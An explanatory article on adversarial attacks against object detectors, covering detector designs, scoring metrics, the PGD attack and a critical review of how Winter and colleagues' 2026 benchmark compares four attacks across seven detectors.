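# Adversarial attacks on object detectors: fair comparison, transfer between architectures, and adversarial training

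## What does an adversarial attack do to an object detector?

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each one and gives it a label such as "car" or "person". Self-driving cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems use detectors. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that causes the detector to make a mistake, such as missing a pedestrian or labeling a bus "train". Researchers call the change a perturbation and the changed image an adversarial image.

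Researchers first found such images for classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture, and most work on attack and defence still concerns classifiers. Results for detectors are fewer and hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by running four published attacks against seven detectors under the same conditions, then training two of the detectors on attacked images.

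### The parts of a detector

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a class label and four numbers that define a box, such as the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that many detectors also give each box a confidence score for every class, and often an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object. Software that uses a detector normally ignores boxes with low scores, so an attacker can do harm by changing only the scores.

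A detector has two main parts. The backbone turns the image into features, a coarse grid of numbers that describes which visual patterns occur where. The detection head turns the features into boxes and labels. Engineers often call the layers in between a "neck", but here they count as part of the head. In one typical design, the backbone shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 15, with 2,048 numbers at each position. Developers usually pre-train the backbone on image classification, for which far more labelled data exist, and then train the whole detector on images with annotated boxes. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, note that researchers have developed the two parts in parallel, designing backbones largely without regard to the head.

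Detectors fall into families according to their heads. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first stage slides a small network over the feature grid and, at each position, considers nine reference rectangles called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, so there are about 21,600 anchors per image. The network gives each anchor an objectness score and a correction to its position and size. The second stage refines the boxes of the highest-scoring proposals and labels them.

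One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels in a single pass, usually for speed. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lays three grids of different fineness over the image and predicts three boxes in every cell. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its coordinates, one for objectness and 80 for the classes of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. YOLOv3 still starts from anchors, whose sizes developers have to choose in advance, and later designs tried to remove that step (*One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). One of them is FCOS, which predicts three things at each position of the feature grid: the class scores, the distances to the four sides of the box, and a "centre-ness" score that is high near the middle of an object (*Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, 2020). YOLOX, a newer YOLO model, also works without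 anchors.

All these detectors tend to produce several nearly identical boxes for one object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards others of the same class that overlap it too much. This step is outside the neural network, and some attacks exploit it directly.

The third family replaces much of this design with a transformer, a network in which every position of the input can draw on information from every other. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first widely used example. DETR always outputs the same number of predictions, far more than an image normally has objects. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, and the network learns to output "no object" for the rest. Because a duplicate box counts as an error in training,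 DETR needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much stronger detector of the same kind, also called DINO but unrelated to the self-supervised vision model of that name. It refines a set of adjustable starting boxes layer by layer, and it learns partly by reconstructing true boxes from noisy copies.

The phrase "transformer-based detector" is ambiguous because a detector's backbone and head are chosen separately. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) lists three combinations: a transformer backbone with an older head, a convolutional backbone (one that passes small filters across the image) with a transformer head, and transformers throughout. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, DETR has a convolutional backbone, even though it is known as the transformer detector. Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines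 each object, has a transformer backbone there.

| Detector | Head | Backbone in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage, anchors | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage, anchors | Swin-T (transformer) |
| YOLOv3 | one-stage, anchors | Darknet-53 (convolutional) |
| FCOS | one-stage, no anchors | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
| YOLOX | one-stage, no anchors | CSPNet (convolutional) |
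| DETR | transformer | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
| DINO | transformer | Swin-L (transformer) |

The same head can also be used with different backbones. Zhang and colleagues' DINO scored 51.3 points on COCO with a ResNet-50 and 63.2 with the much larger Swin-L. The Swin-L version was also trained on another 1.7 million annotated images, so the backbone does not account for the whole gap.

### How researchers score a detector

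A detector rarely places a box exactly where a human annotator drew it, so evaluation needs a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. If the prediction is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct if its label is also right, and the second counts as an error.

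Suppose a set of test images contains four dogs and a detector outputs five boxes labelled "dog". In order of confidence, they are correct (0.95), correct (0.90), wrong (0.70), correct (0.60) and wrong (0.30). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, here 3/5. Recall is the share of the true objects that the detector found, here 3/4. Both depend on the confidence cut-off. Keeping only boxes with a confidence above 0.8 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

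Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a cut-off. To calculate it, we go down the list and record the precision at each correct box, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The dog that the detector missed counts as zero, so the average over the four dogs is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve in slightly different ways, which can shift the result a little. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. If the detector has an AP of 0.50 on cats, its mAP for the two classes is 0.59.

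Papers define mAP differently. Winter and colleagues compute it at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as many attack papers do, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term for an average over several thresholds. The COCO benchmark also averages over thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of definition can change a comparison considerably. Redmon and Farhadi reported that YOLOv3 scored 57.9 at the 0.5 threshold, against 59.1 for a rival detector, RetinaNet. On the COCO average the gap was wider, 33.0 against 39.1, because YOLOv3 found the objects but placed its boxes less exactly.

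Redmon and Farhadi also complained that mAP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class. An attack that halves every confidence score leaves that order, and so the mAP, unchanged, but a car that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.5 would no longer register any of the three dogs that the detector had found. Conversely, an attack that lowers the second dog's confidence from 0.90 to 0.20 reduces AP from 0.69 to 0.57, even though the detector still outputs the same five boxes.

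### From the training loss to an attack

Developers train a detector by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the annotations. For detectors the loss is typically a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

(leaving out the weights). Winter and colleagues give a common choice for each:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i \in O} \sum_{c} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat{p}_i^{(c)}$$

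$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} \text{SmoothL1}\big(b_i^{(j)} - \hat{b}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, o_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1 - o_i) \log (1 - \hat{o}_i) \,\big]$$

The classification term depends only on the probability $\hat{p}$ that the detector assigned to the true class, because $y$ is 1 for that class and 0 for all others. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The localisation term compares the predicted box $\hat{b}$ with the true box $b$, coordinate by coordinate. SmoothL1 is half the square of the error when the absolute error is below 1, and the absolute error minus 0.5 otherwise, so one very wrong box does not dominate the loss. The objectness term compares the predicted score $\hat{o}$ with the true value $o$, which is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 if it does not.

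The first two sums cover only the set $O$ of candidate boxes that training has paired with a true object, while the objectness sum covers all $N$ candidates, including the thousands on empty background. Under this form of the loss, a phantom object on an empty road raises only the objectness term. Not every detector has that term. DETR treats "no object" as one more class, and Li and colleagues write the detection loss with only class and box terms.

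An attacker turns the training problem around. The detector's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $y$ is its true boxes and labels. The condition limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 allows each to change by up to about 3 percent of the range. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can instead maximise the loss for the true label minus the loss for the desired one.

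Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the reference attack on classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, \theta, y)) \big)$$

The attacker starts from the clean image or from a random point within the budget, runs the detector and computes the loss. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at each pixel value shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the budget back within it. For a limit on each pixel, this projection is clipping, which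 *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes as $\min(x_i + \epsilon, \max(x_i - \epsilon, a_i))$, where $a_i$ is the value after the step. A second clip keeps the result between 0 and 255.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, PGD can move a pixel value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128, changing it by 2 at each step. If the first two gradients are positive, the value rises to 122 and then 124. The third gradient may well be negative because the other pixels have also changed, and the value then drops back to 122. If the next four gradients are positive, the value rises to 124, 126 and 128, and the last step would take it to 130, but PGD clips it to 128. A change of 8 is hard to spot in a single pixel, but a colour image of 640 by 480 has 921,600 such values, and PGD pushes nearly all of them in whichever direction harms detection.

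With a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image, the procedure reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. Small steps generally make the attack stronger because later steps can correct earlier ones. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes on detectors and found that a step of a quarter of the budget did the most damage. They used 20 such steps and a budget of 8 to attack a normally trained Faster R-CNN. Its AP at the 0.5 threshold fell from 80.4 on clean images to 0.1 when they maximised the classification loss alone, and to 0.2 when they maximised the box loss alone. It makes sense that attacking either loss is enough if both depend on features from the same backbone.

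Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. But this evidence comes from classifiers of small images, and a detector's loss has more parts that an attacker can choose to target.

### The ways in which a detector can fail

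A classifier under attack either keeps the right label or loses it. A detector has to get the existence, the position and the label of every object right, and it also has to stay silent about the background. Winter and colleagues sort attacks by which of these they break:

- **Vanishing:** the detector misses an object that is there.
- **Mislabelling:** it finds the object but gives it the wrong class.
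- **Fabrication:** it reports objects that do not exist.
- **Random output:** the predictions become wrong in no particular way, with some objects gone, others renamed and new ones added.
- **Shifted boxes:** the label survives but the box ends up in the wrong place.

An attacker can cause different errors by targeting different parts of the detector's output or training loss. Nguyen and colleagues describe vanishing attacks, which lower the objectness scores of candidate boxes, and fabrication attacks, which raise them. To mislabel an object, the attacker minimises the loss for a false label. To get random output, the attacker can simply maximise the whole training loss. An attack can shift a box by changing its coordinates or by exploiting non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. ShiftAttack, for example, raises the confidence of badly placed candidates so that they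 replace the well-placed ones. Some fabrication attacks also slow the detector down by creating more boxes than non-maximum suppression can process quickly.

The four dogs show how these failures look in the score. Each row below changes one thing about the clean list of five boxes.

| Change | AP for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| The most confident dog vanishes | 0.42 |
| The same dog gets the label "cat" | 0.42 |
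| A phantom dog appears with confidence 0.99 | 0.44 |
| The most confident box shifts to an IoU below 0.5 | 0.25 |

Vanishing and mislabelling lower the dog class's score by the same amount, although mislabelling also adds a false cat. The shifted box lowers it most, because it counts as both a missed dog and a false alarm at the top of the list. For a driver, though, a vanished box might be worse than a shifted one, which still marks an obstacle. A drop in mAP therefore shows that an attack worked but not how, which is why Winter and colleagues add separate scores for finding objects (AP_loc) and for labelling them (CSR).

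### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradients that PGD uses requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has that access and knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of these and can at most send images to the detector and observe its predictions. Grey-box attacks lie in between; for instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

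The line between grey-box and black-box attacks is not firm. EBAD, one of the attacks in the benchmark, improves its images by repeatedly querying a detector. Nguyen and colleagues list it as black-box, while Winter and colleagues call it grey-box because it reads the detector's loss value, which an outsider would not normally get.

An attacker who lacks gradients from the detector under attack can compute the perturbation on a different detector and hope that it carries over, which is called transfer. Detectors can then have up to three roles. The surrogate is the detector that the attacker can inspect and uses to compute the perturbation. The victim is a detector that the attacker queries while refining the perturbation, though many papers use the word for any model under attack. The target is the detector on which the finished image is tested. Someone who computes a perturbation on Faster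 R-CNN and then tries it on DINO has a surrogate and a target but no victim. In a plain white-box attack, one detector is both surrogate and target. Winter and colleagues let EBAD query one of its own surrogates, which is therefore also the victim, while DETR, FCOS, YOLOX and DINO serve only as targets.

An attack transfers between detectors to the extent that they share weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models with different training may rely on different features. They distinguish transfer to a detector that differs only in its backbone from transfer to a different detection algorithm, and an attack can achieve the first without the second.

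The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on adversarial images with the correct boxes and labels so that it learns to resist the perturbation. Developers can compute those images once, before training starts, or recompute them throughout training against the current model.

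## Why can published attack results not be compared, and what must a common benchmark hold fixed?

Papers that propose an attack on object detectors usually report how far it lowers a detector's score. These figures depend so heavily on the test conditions that comparing them across papers is a poor way to judge which attack is stronger.

Two groups reported very different results for EBAD, the attack that refines its images by repeatedly querying a detector. Winter and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both ran it against YOLOv3, computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, and let each pixel value change by at most 10. Winter and colleagues saw mAP fall from 75.8 to 22.0, a relative drop of 71 percent, while Nguyen and colleagues saw it fall from 52.8 to 42.4, a relative drop of 20 percent.

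Nguyen and colleagues tested on COCO and stopped the attack after ten queries, while Winter and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC, another standard dataset of everyday photographs, and kept the attack's default settings. The choice of images and how long the attack could run could each affect the results, and neither paper tests them separately. COCO photographs also tend to contain more objects, so relabelling one object, as EBAD tries to do, probably lowers the total score less.

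Papers can even disagree about which attack is stronger. CAA is another mislabelling attack, which exploits the tendency of certain objects to appear together. With CAA and EBAD both set to a strength of 10, Winter and colleagues found that CAA hurt YOLOv3 more (a drop of 84 percent, compared with 71 percent for EBAD), while Nguyen and colleagues found that it hurt YOLOv3 less (16 percent, compared with 20 percent). This is partly because the setting in CAA's own code limits each step of the attack and not the total change.

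### How the original papers differ

Winter and colleagues surveyed the literature and listed how each attack's inventors had tested it. Five of the recent attacks show the range of testing methods.

| Attack | Intended failure | Test images | Detectors | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD | random output | VOC2012 | 8 | mAP |
| EBAD | mislabelling | COCO, VOC2007 | 11 | success rate |
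| ASC | vanishing | COCO, Cityscapes, BDD100K | 8 | success rate |
| ShiftAttack | shifted boxes | COCO, VOC2007, VOC2012 | 12 | success rate |
| PhantomSponges | fabrication, delay | BDD100K, MTSD, LISA, VOC | 3 | boxes created, time, recall |

The five papers have only one detector in common, YOLOv3, and no common set of images. OSFD and ASC share no test images because ASC was not tested on VOC. Two papers that name the same dataset may also have used different parts of it. OSFD, for instance, was tested on a sample of 2,000 images from VOC2012. Special-purpose attacks are even harder to compare, because they are tested on aerial photographs or scored only on the class "person".

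The attacker's access to the detector varies too. Some papers assume full access to the detector under attack, while EBAD needs only its loss value. Nguyen and colleagues report that several papers allowed 5,000 to 100,000 queries per attack. They consider this impractical because the operator of a real system could easily notice so many queries.

Two studies that name the same detector may have tested different models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries distribute different trained weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them. Such differences can greatly affect results. Winter and colleagues found that TOG, an older attack, did far less damage to a second implementation of YOLOv3 than to the one it was computed on.

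Earlier attempts at a common test were narrow. Du and colleagues ran 13 attacks on 18 detectors in the largest one that Nguyen and colleagues list, but 11 of the attacks came from work on image classification. Others covered only white-box attacks or only a single patch attack.

### Three meanings of "success rate"

Many attack papers report a success rate in place of mAP. This makes sense for an attack with a narrow aim, because mAP mixes all kinds of error together. But each paper then has to decide what counts as a success, and the answers differ. Winter and colleagues give three definitions:

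- **EBAD** uses a "fooling rate", the share of images in which the object under attack gets the wrong label that the attacker chose, in a box that overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.3.
- **ASC** counts a prediction as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that depends on the detector. Because ASC tries to make objects vanish, the attack succeeds when no correct prediction is left.
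- **ShiftAttack** uses the share of objects that have lost every correct box but still have a wrong box with the right label and a valid overlap.

Suppose an image contains a bus and the attacker wants the detector to call it a train. The table shows how each definition would treat three possible results, assuming that an IoU of 0.4 counts as a valid overlap for ShiftAttack.

| Output for the bus | EBAD | ASC | ShiftAttack |
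|---|---|---|---|
| "train", IoU 0.4 | success | success | failure |
| "bus", IoU 0.4 | failure | success | success |
| no box | failure | success | failure |

ASC's definition is the loosest of these, since any result without a well-placed box counts as a success. The definitions also use different units, with EBAD measuring the share of images and ShiftAttack the share of objects. If 100 images contain ten objects each and an attack relabels one object in every image, its fooling rate measured by image is 100 percent, although the detector still handles 900 of the 1,000 objects correctly.

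Other papers define the attack success rate in still other ways. Nguyen and colleagues mention a patch attack whose inventors counted a success only when every box in the image disappeared. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of physical attacks, defines the rate as one minus the attacked score divided by the clean score, which Winter and colleagues call the relative drop. A success rate of 40 percent can therefore be a relative fall in mAP in one paper and the share of objects mislabelled in another.

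### The protocol of Winter and colleagues

Winter and colleagues responded by choosing one set of detectors, one set of images and one set of scores for every attack.

All seven detectors come from MMDetection, an open-source library that offers many detectors in a common format, and all have weights trained on COCO. The set includes YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN because attack papers use them most often. The other five broaden the range of heads and backbones. Three of the seven serve as surrogates.

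| Detector | Clean mAP | Surrogate for |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | CAA, EBAD, OSFD, PhantomSponges |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | CAA, EBAD, OSFD |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | OSFD |
| FCOS | 78.9 | none |
| DETR | 80.3 | none |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | none |
| DINO | 89.6 | none |

YOLOv3 and DINO have different clean scores, so a loss of 15 points is 20 percent of YOLOv3's score but 17 percent of DINO's. Winter and colleagues therefore compare detectors by their relative drops.

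Software partly determined the choice of surrogates. The published code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD depends on older versions of MMDetection that do not include the newest detectors. DINO and YOLOX, the two detectors with the highest clean scores, were therefore tested only against attacks computed on other models. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the two detectors' apparent robustness.

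Every test uses the VOC2007 test set. VOC's classes are a subset of COCO's, so a detector trained on COCO can label VOC objects without further training, and many attack papers already use this combination. For every attack, a prediction needs an IoU above 0.5 to count, instead of the 0.3 in EBAD's own fooling rate. All tests use the same three scores, mAP, AP_loc and CSR.

The attacks had to be recent, effective and available as public code. Winter and colleagues chose OSFD for random output, EBAD for mislabelling and PhantomSponges for fabrication, and added CAA because of its unusual use of context. They rejected TOG because it transfers poorly and AFOG because resizing the image undid most of its effect. LGP also has public code, according to their survey, but they did not test it, presumably because it causes random output, which OSFD already covered.

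The protocol also specifies which models and data each attack can use to compute a perturbation. CAA has full access to both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. OSFD has full access to one surrogate at a time. EBAD uses Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and also queries one of them as its victim. PhantomSponges works only on YOLO models and needs training data, so it gets YOLOv3 and the separate VOC2007 training and validation images. Winter and colleagues then run all seven detectors on the images each attack produces.

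### Why patches and physical attacks are missing

The benchmark covers only digital attacks that may alter the whole image. It leaves out patch attacks, which can completely alter a small area but nothing outside it, and physical attacks, which change the scene before the camera records it, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

Patch attacks are hard to compare with attacks on the whole image because the two need different measures. A whole-image attack tries to stay invisible, so researchers can measure it by how much the pixels change. A patch is usually visible by design, so what matters is its size, its shape and how natural it looks. There is no obvious way to equate a 50-pixel sticker with a faint change to every pixel. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they included two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, in their comparison. A limit of 10 on the change to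 each pixel value made both attacks useless, so they lifted the limit for those two. This made the comparison unequal, because the patches could take any colour while the other attacks had to stay within the limit.

Physical attacks are hard to repeat because their success depends on the printer, the lighting and the camera angle. Winter and colleagues argue that a digital benchmark cannot standardise these conditions. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable, but it limits what the results mean for safety, because someone who wants to fool a passing car can put a sticker on a sign far more easily than alter the pixels inside the car's computer.

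### What the protocol leaves uneven

Winter and colleagues tested every attack on the same images and detectors, but did not set a common limit on how much an attack could change an image. They ran each attack at its default settings and tried other strengths only for CAA and EBAD. Some attacks therefore changed the images more visibly than others. In the main comparison, the average LPIPS (a higher value means a more visible change) was 0.40 for EBAD, 0.31 for CAA, 0.23 for PhantomSponges and 0.17 to 0.20 for OSFD.

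Unequal visibility matters less for OSFD than for the other attacks. When computed on YOLOv3, OSFD did more damage than EBAD to all seven detectors even though its changes were less visible, so a comparison at equal visibility would probably widen its lead. The ranking of CAA and EBAD is less certain. The attacks also had no common limit on computing time, and CAA took 84 seconds per image while EBAD took 17.

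The attacks also use different numbers of surrogates, two each for CAA and EBAD and one for OSFD. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number can make a large difference. In their tests, EBAD lowered DETR's score by 17 percent with two surrogates and by 25 percent with four. Again, this puts OSFD at a disadvantage, which makes its results look more impressive.

EBAD has an advantage in its access to the victim's loss, but it is at a disadvantage when its images are tested on other detectors. It combines the weighted losses of several surrogates. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), which introduced EBAD, reports that adjusting these weights to the victim makes the attack stronger. In the benchmark, the weights are adjusted to YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN but never to DETR or DINO, so the transfer results show how EBAD performs without one of its main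 features.

PhantomSponges computes a single perturbation and adds it to every image, whereas the other three attacks compute a new one for each image. Such universal attacks are generally weaker, but they take almost no computation to apply once the perturbation exists. PhantomSponges is also designed to preserve the detections of real objects while adding false ones, and to slow the detector down. The benchmark does not measure this delay, so a small drop in mAP is weak evidence that the attack failed.

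None of the four attacks specialises in making objects vanish. Winter and colleagues explain that the only recent vanishing attacks with usable public code were patches. This gap matters because a missed pedestrian is one of the errors people worry about most. The benchmark does capture some missed objects, because OSFD's random output includes them. Nguyen and colleagues did include TOG's vanishing version, which lowered mAP by 31 percent on Faster R-CNN and by 39 percent on YOLOv3.

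Finally, Winter and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They give a spread across images for the visibility measures, but only a single figure for each attack's damage. This hardly matters for a gap as wide as the one between OSFD and EBAD on most detectors, but it does for smaller gaps. For example, they cite YOLOX as a sign that EBAD transfers better than CAA, because EBAD caused a drop of 12.1 percent there and CAA a drop of 10.6 percent. A second run with a different random start might narrow or reverse that difference.

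### What other benchmarks hold fixed

Nguyen and colleagues made almost the opposite choice about what to equalise. Their evaluation appeared online in 2024 and in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in May 2025. In the main test, they ran five attacks with public code against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on the 5,000 images of the COCO 2017 validation set. Each attack could query the detector at most ten times, and all except the two patch attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10. All ran on the same type of graphics card, with detector weights from one version of MMDetection. The evaluation leaves out success rates because their definitions conflict.

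The main test probably uses a single overlap threshold of 0.5, as the paper's later transfer test does, although the paper defines mAP as an average over thresholds. YOLOv3's clean score of 52.8 would be far too high for such an average.

The results for Faster R-CNN show how much the limit on queries matters.

| Attack | Drop in mAP, ten queries (%) | Drop in mAP, one query (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 55.6 | 16.9 |
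| TOG, vanishing | 30.8 | 22.9 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 22.4 | 24.3 |
| DPAttack (patch) | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| CAA | 16.7 | 6.4 |
| DPatch (patch) | 6.4 | 4.8 |

With ten queries, TOG's untargeted version came first by a wide margin, and it also led on YOLOv3 with a drop of 60 percent. It took less than four seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and less than one on YOLOv3. With a single query it fell to fifth place, behind both versions of EBAD. DPatch did badly under both limits, but its inventors designed it to run for thousands of steps. An equal query limit therefore favours attacks that need few queries.

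TOG ranked first in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, who gave it full access to the detector under attack. Winter and colleagues excluded it from their later benchmark because they wanted attacks that would work on unseen detectors. Only CAA and EBAD appear in both benchmarks, and OSFD, the strongest attack in the later one, does not appear in the earlier one.

Nguyen and colleagues studied transfer separately, and only with EBAD. They ran it on all 49 pairings of seven surrogates and seven victims, using 500 images to save time, and then tested finished adversarial images on 26 detectors, most of which had not been used to compute the perturbation. The larger test included a control with random noise of the same maximum size. This noise lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 5.9 percent and YOLOv3's by 2.8 percent. A transferred attack that lowers a detector's score by 5 percent may therefore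 do little more than noise would. Winter and colleagues report no such control, so their smallest drops are hard to interpret.

Physical attacks are hard to repeat under identical conditions, so Lian and colleagues tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator. They imported the patterns of 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs and photographed the objects with a virtual camera. They kept the weather, sun position, distance and viewing angle the same for each attack, which isn't possible on a real street. For comparison, they also rendered clean objects and objects with random noise. They then ran 48 detectors on the images, again with MMDetection, in more than 8,000 evaluations.

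Lian and colleagues recommend average recall over mAP as the main score. Recall is the share of true objects the detector finds, so it suits attacks meant to hide a car or a person, but it would not reflect an attack that only adds phantom objects.

The simulator can show which of two patterns works better under the same simulated sunlight, which partly answers the objection that physical attacks are impossible to standardise. But its scores may not hold on real roads, because the patterns are put into it without being printed, and printing can change their colours and blur their details. Nguyen and colleagues consider the match between simulated and real images an open problem for this kind of test.

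Defences need a common test as much as attacks do. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, with two attack goals and four measures, using a dataset they built of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. They found that average precision on the attacked object tracked a defence's performance more closely than how accurately the defence located the patch, which researchers often use to judge patch defences. The two measures could differ because a defence might find a patch and still fail to recover the person behind it.

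*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also found that many defences failed once the attacker took them into account. Defences that used complex or random models, or that relied on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well. A benchmark that tests defences only against ready-made images would have missed this. The paper's comparison is digital, and it leaves patches printed on clothes or cars to future work.

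Benchmarks for transfer attacks are further ahead in image classification. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred such attacks into six groups and benchmarks them under identical conditions on both convolutional networks and transformers. For detectors, there was no sign by October 2026 of a broader benchmark than the one Winter and colleagues posted that February, or of a revised version of their paper. They promised to release the code for their metrics upon publication, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. Until it does, anyone who wants to add a fifth attack has to reimplement the metrics from the paper's description and get the older attack code running again.

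## How are the damage and the visibility of an attack measured?

An attacker can often do more damage by changing the image more, so a fair comparison has to measure both damage and visibility. Winter and colleagues measure damage with AP_loc and CSR in addition to mAP. They also report four measures of visibility, and which attack changes the image most sometimes depends on the measure.

### AP_loc and CSR

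AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box around a bus counts as correct even if its label is "train". Without any smoothing of the precision-recall curve, it is

$$\text{AP}_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{N_{GT}} \sum_{k \in M} P_k$$

Here $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects, $M$ is the set of boxes that match one of them, and $P_k$ is the precision over all boxes from the most confident down to box $k$.

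CSR, the classification success ratio, is the share of all true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

For each true object, Winter and colleagues take the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5 and check whether its label matches the object's class. $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ that pass this check.

Suppose the test images contain ten buses and nothing else, and the detector normally finds and labels all of them. Of the three attacks in the table, the first two add no false boxes, while the fabrication attack adds ten false bus boxes with higher confidence than the boxes for the real buses.

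| Attack | Found | Correctly labelled | AP_loc | CSR | Accuracy among found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mislabelling | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Vanishing | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fabrication | 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AP_loc behaves as intended. It hardly changes when the detector labels buses as trains and falls sharply when the detector misses them. CSR falls even further under the vanishing attack than under the mislabelling attack, although every bus the detector still finds under the vanishing attack has the right label. CSR therefore doesn't measure classification "independent of localization failures", as Winter and colleagues say it does, because it divides by all ten buses, including those the detector missed. Dividing by the number of buses found would isolate classification, giving 5/9 for the mislabelling attack and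 4/4 for the vanishing attack. That ratio would need the number of found objects beside it, since a detector that finds only one easy bus and labels it correctly also scores 1.

For the first two attacks, CSR also equals the ordinary AP for buses (0.50 and 0.40), so it adds no information beyond mAP. The two scores differ when an attack fabricates objects, because phantom boxes lower mAP and AP_loc but don't change CSR. The exception is a phantom with the wrong label that lands on a real object and has a higher confidence than the correct box.

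The effect of phantoms on AP_loc depends on their confidence. Ten phantoms at the top of the list reduce AP_loc to 0.33, or to 0.50 with the usual smoothing, but ten at the bottom leave it at 1. AP_loc can therefore drop only slightly even when an attack adds many false boxes. PhantomSponges, for instance, lowers YOLOv3's AP_loc by only 10 percent, so the paper's direct count of extra boxes is a better measure of the attack's effect.

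A shifted box lowers both scores, because a box with an IoU below 0.5 counts as neither found nor labelled.

The two scores are more informative together than separately. When EBAD at ε = 30 attacks YOLOv3, AP_loc is 64.1 percent and CSR is 42.0 percent. The detector must have found at least about 64 percent of the objects, so at most about two thirds of those it found had the right label. Under OSFD, AP_loc is only 5.2 percent, although the detector still finds and correctly labels 25.6 percent of the objects (the CSR). Without false boxes, AP_loc would be at least as high as CSR. OSFD must therefore make the detector place many confident boxes in the wrong places, as well as miss objects.

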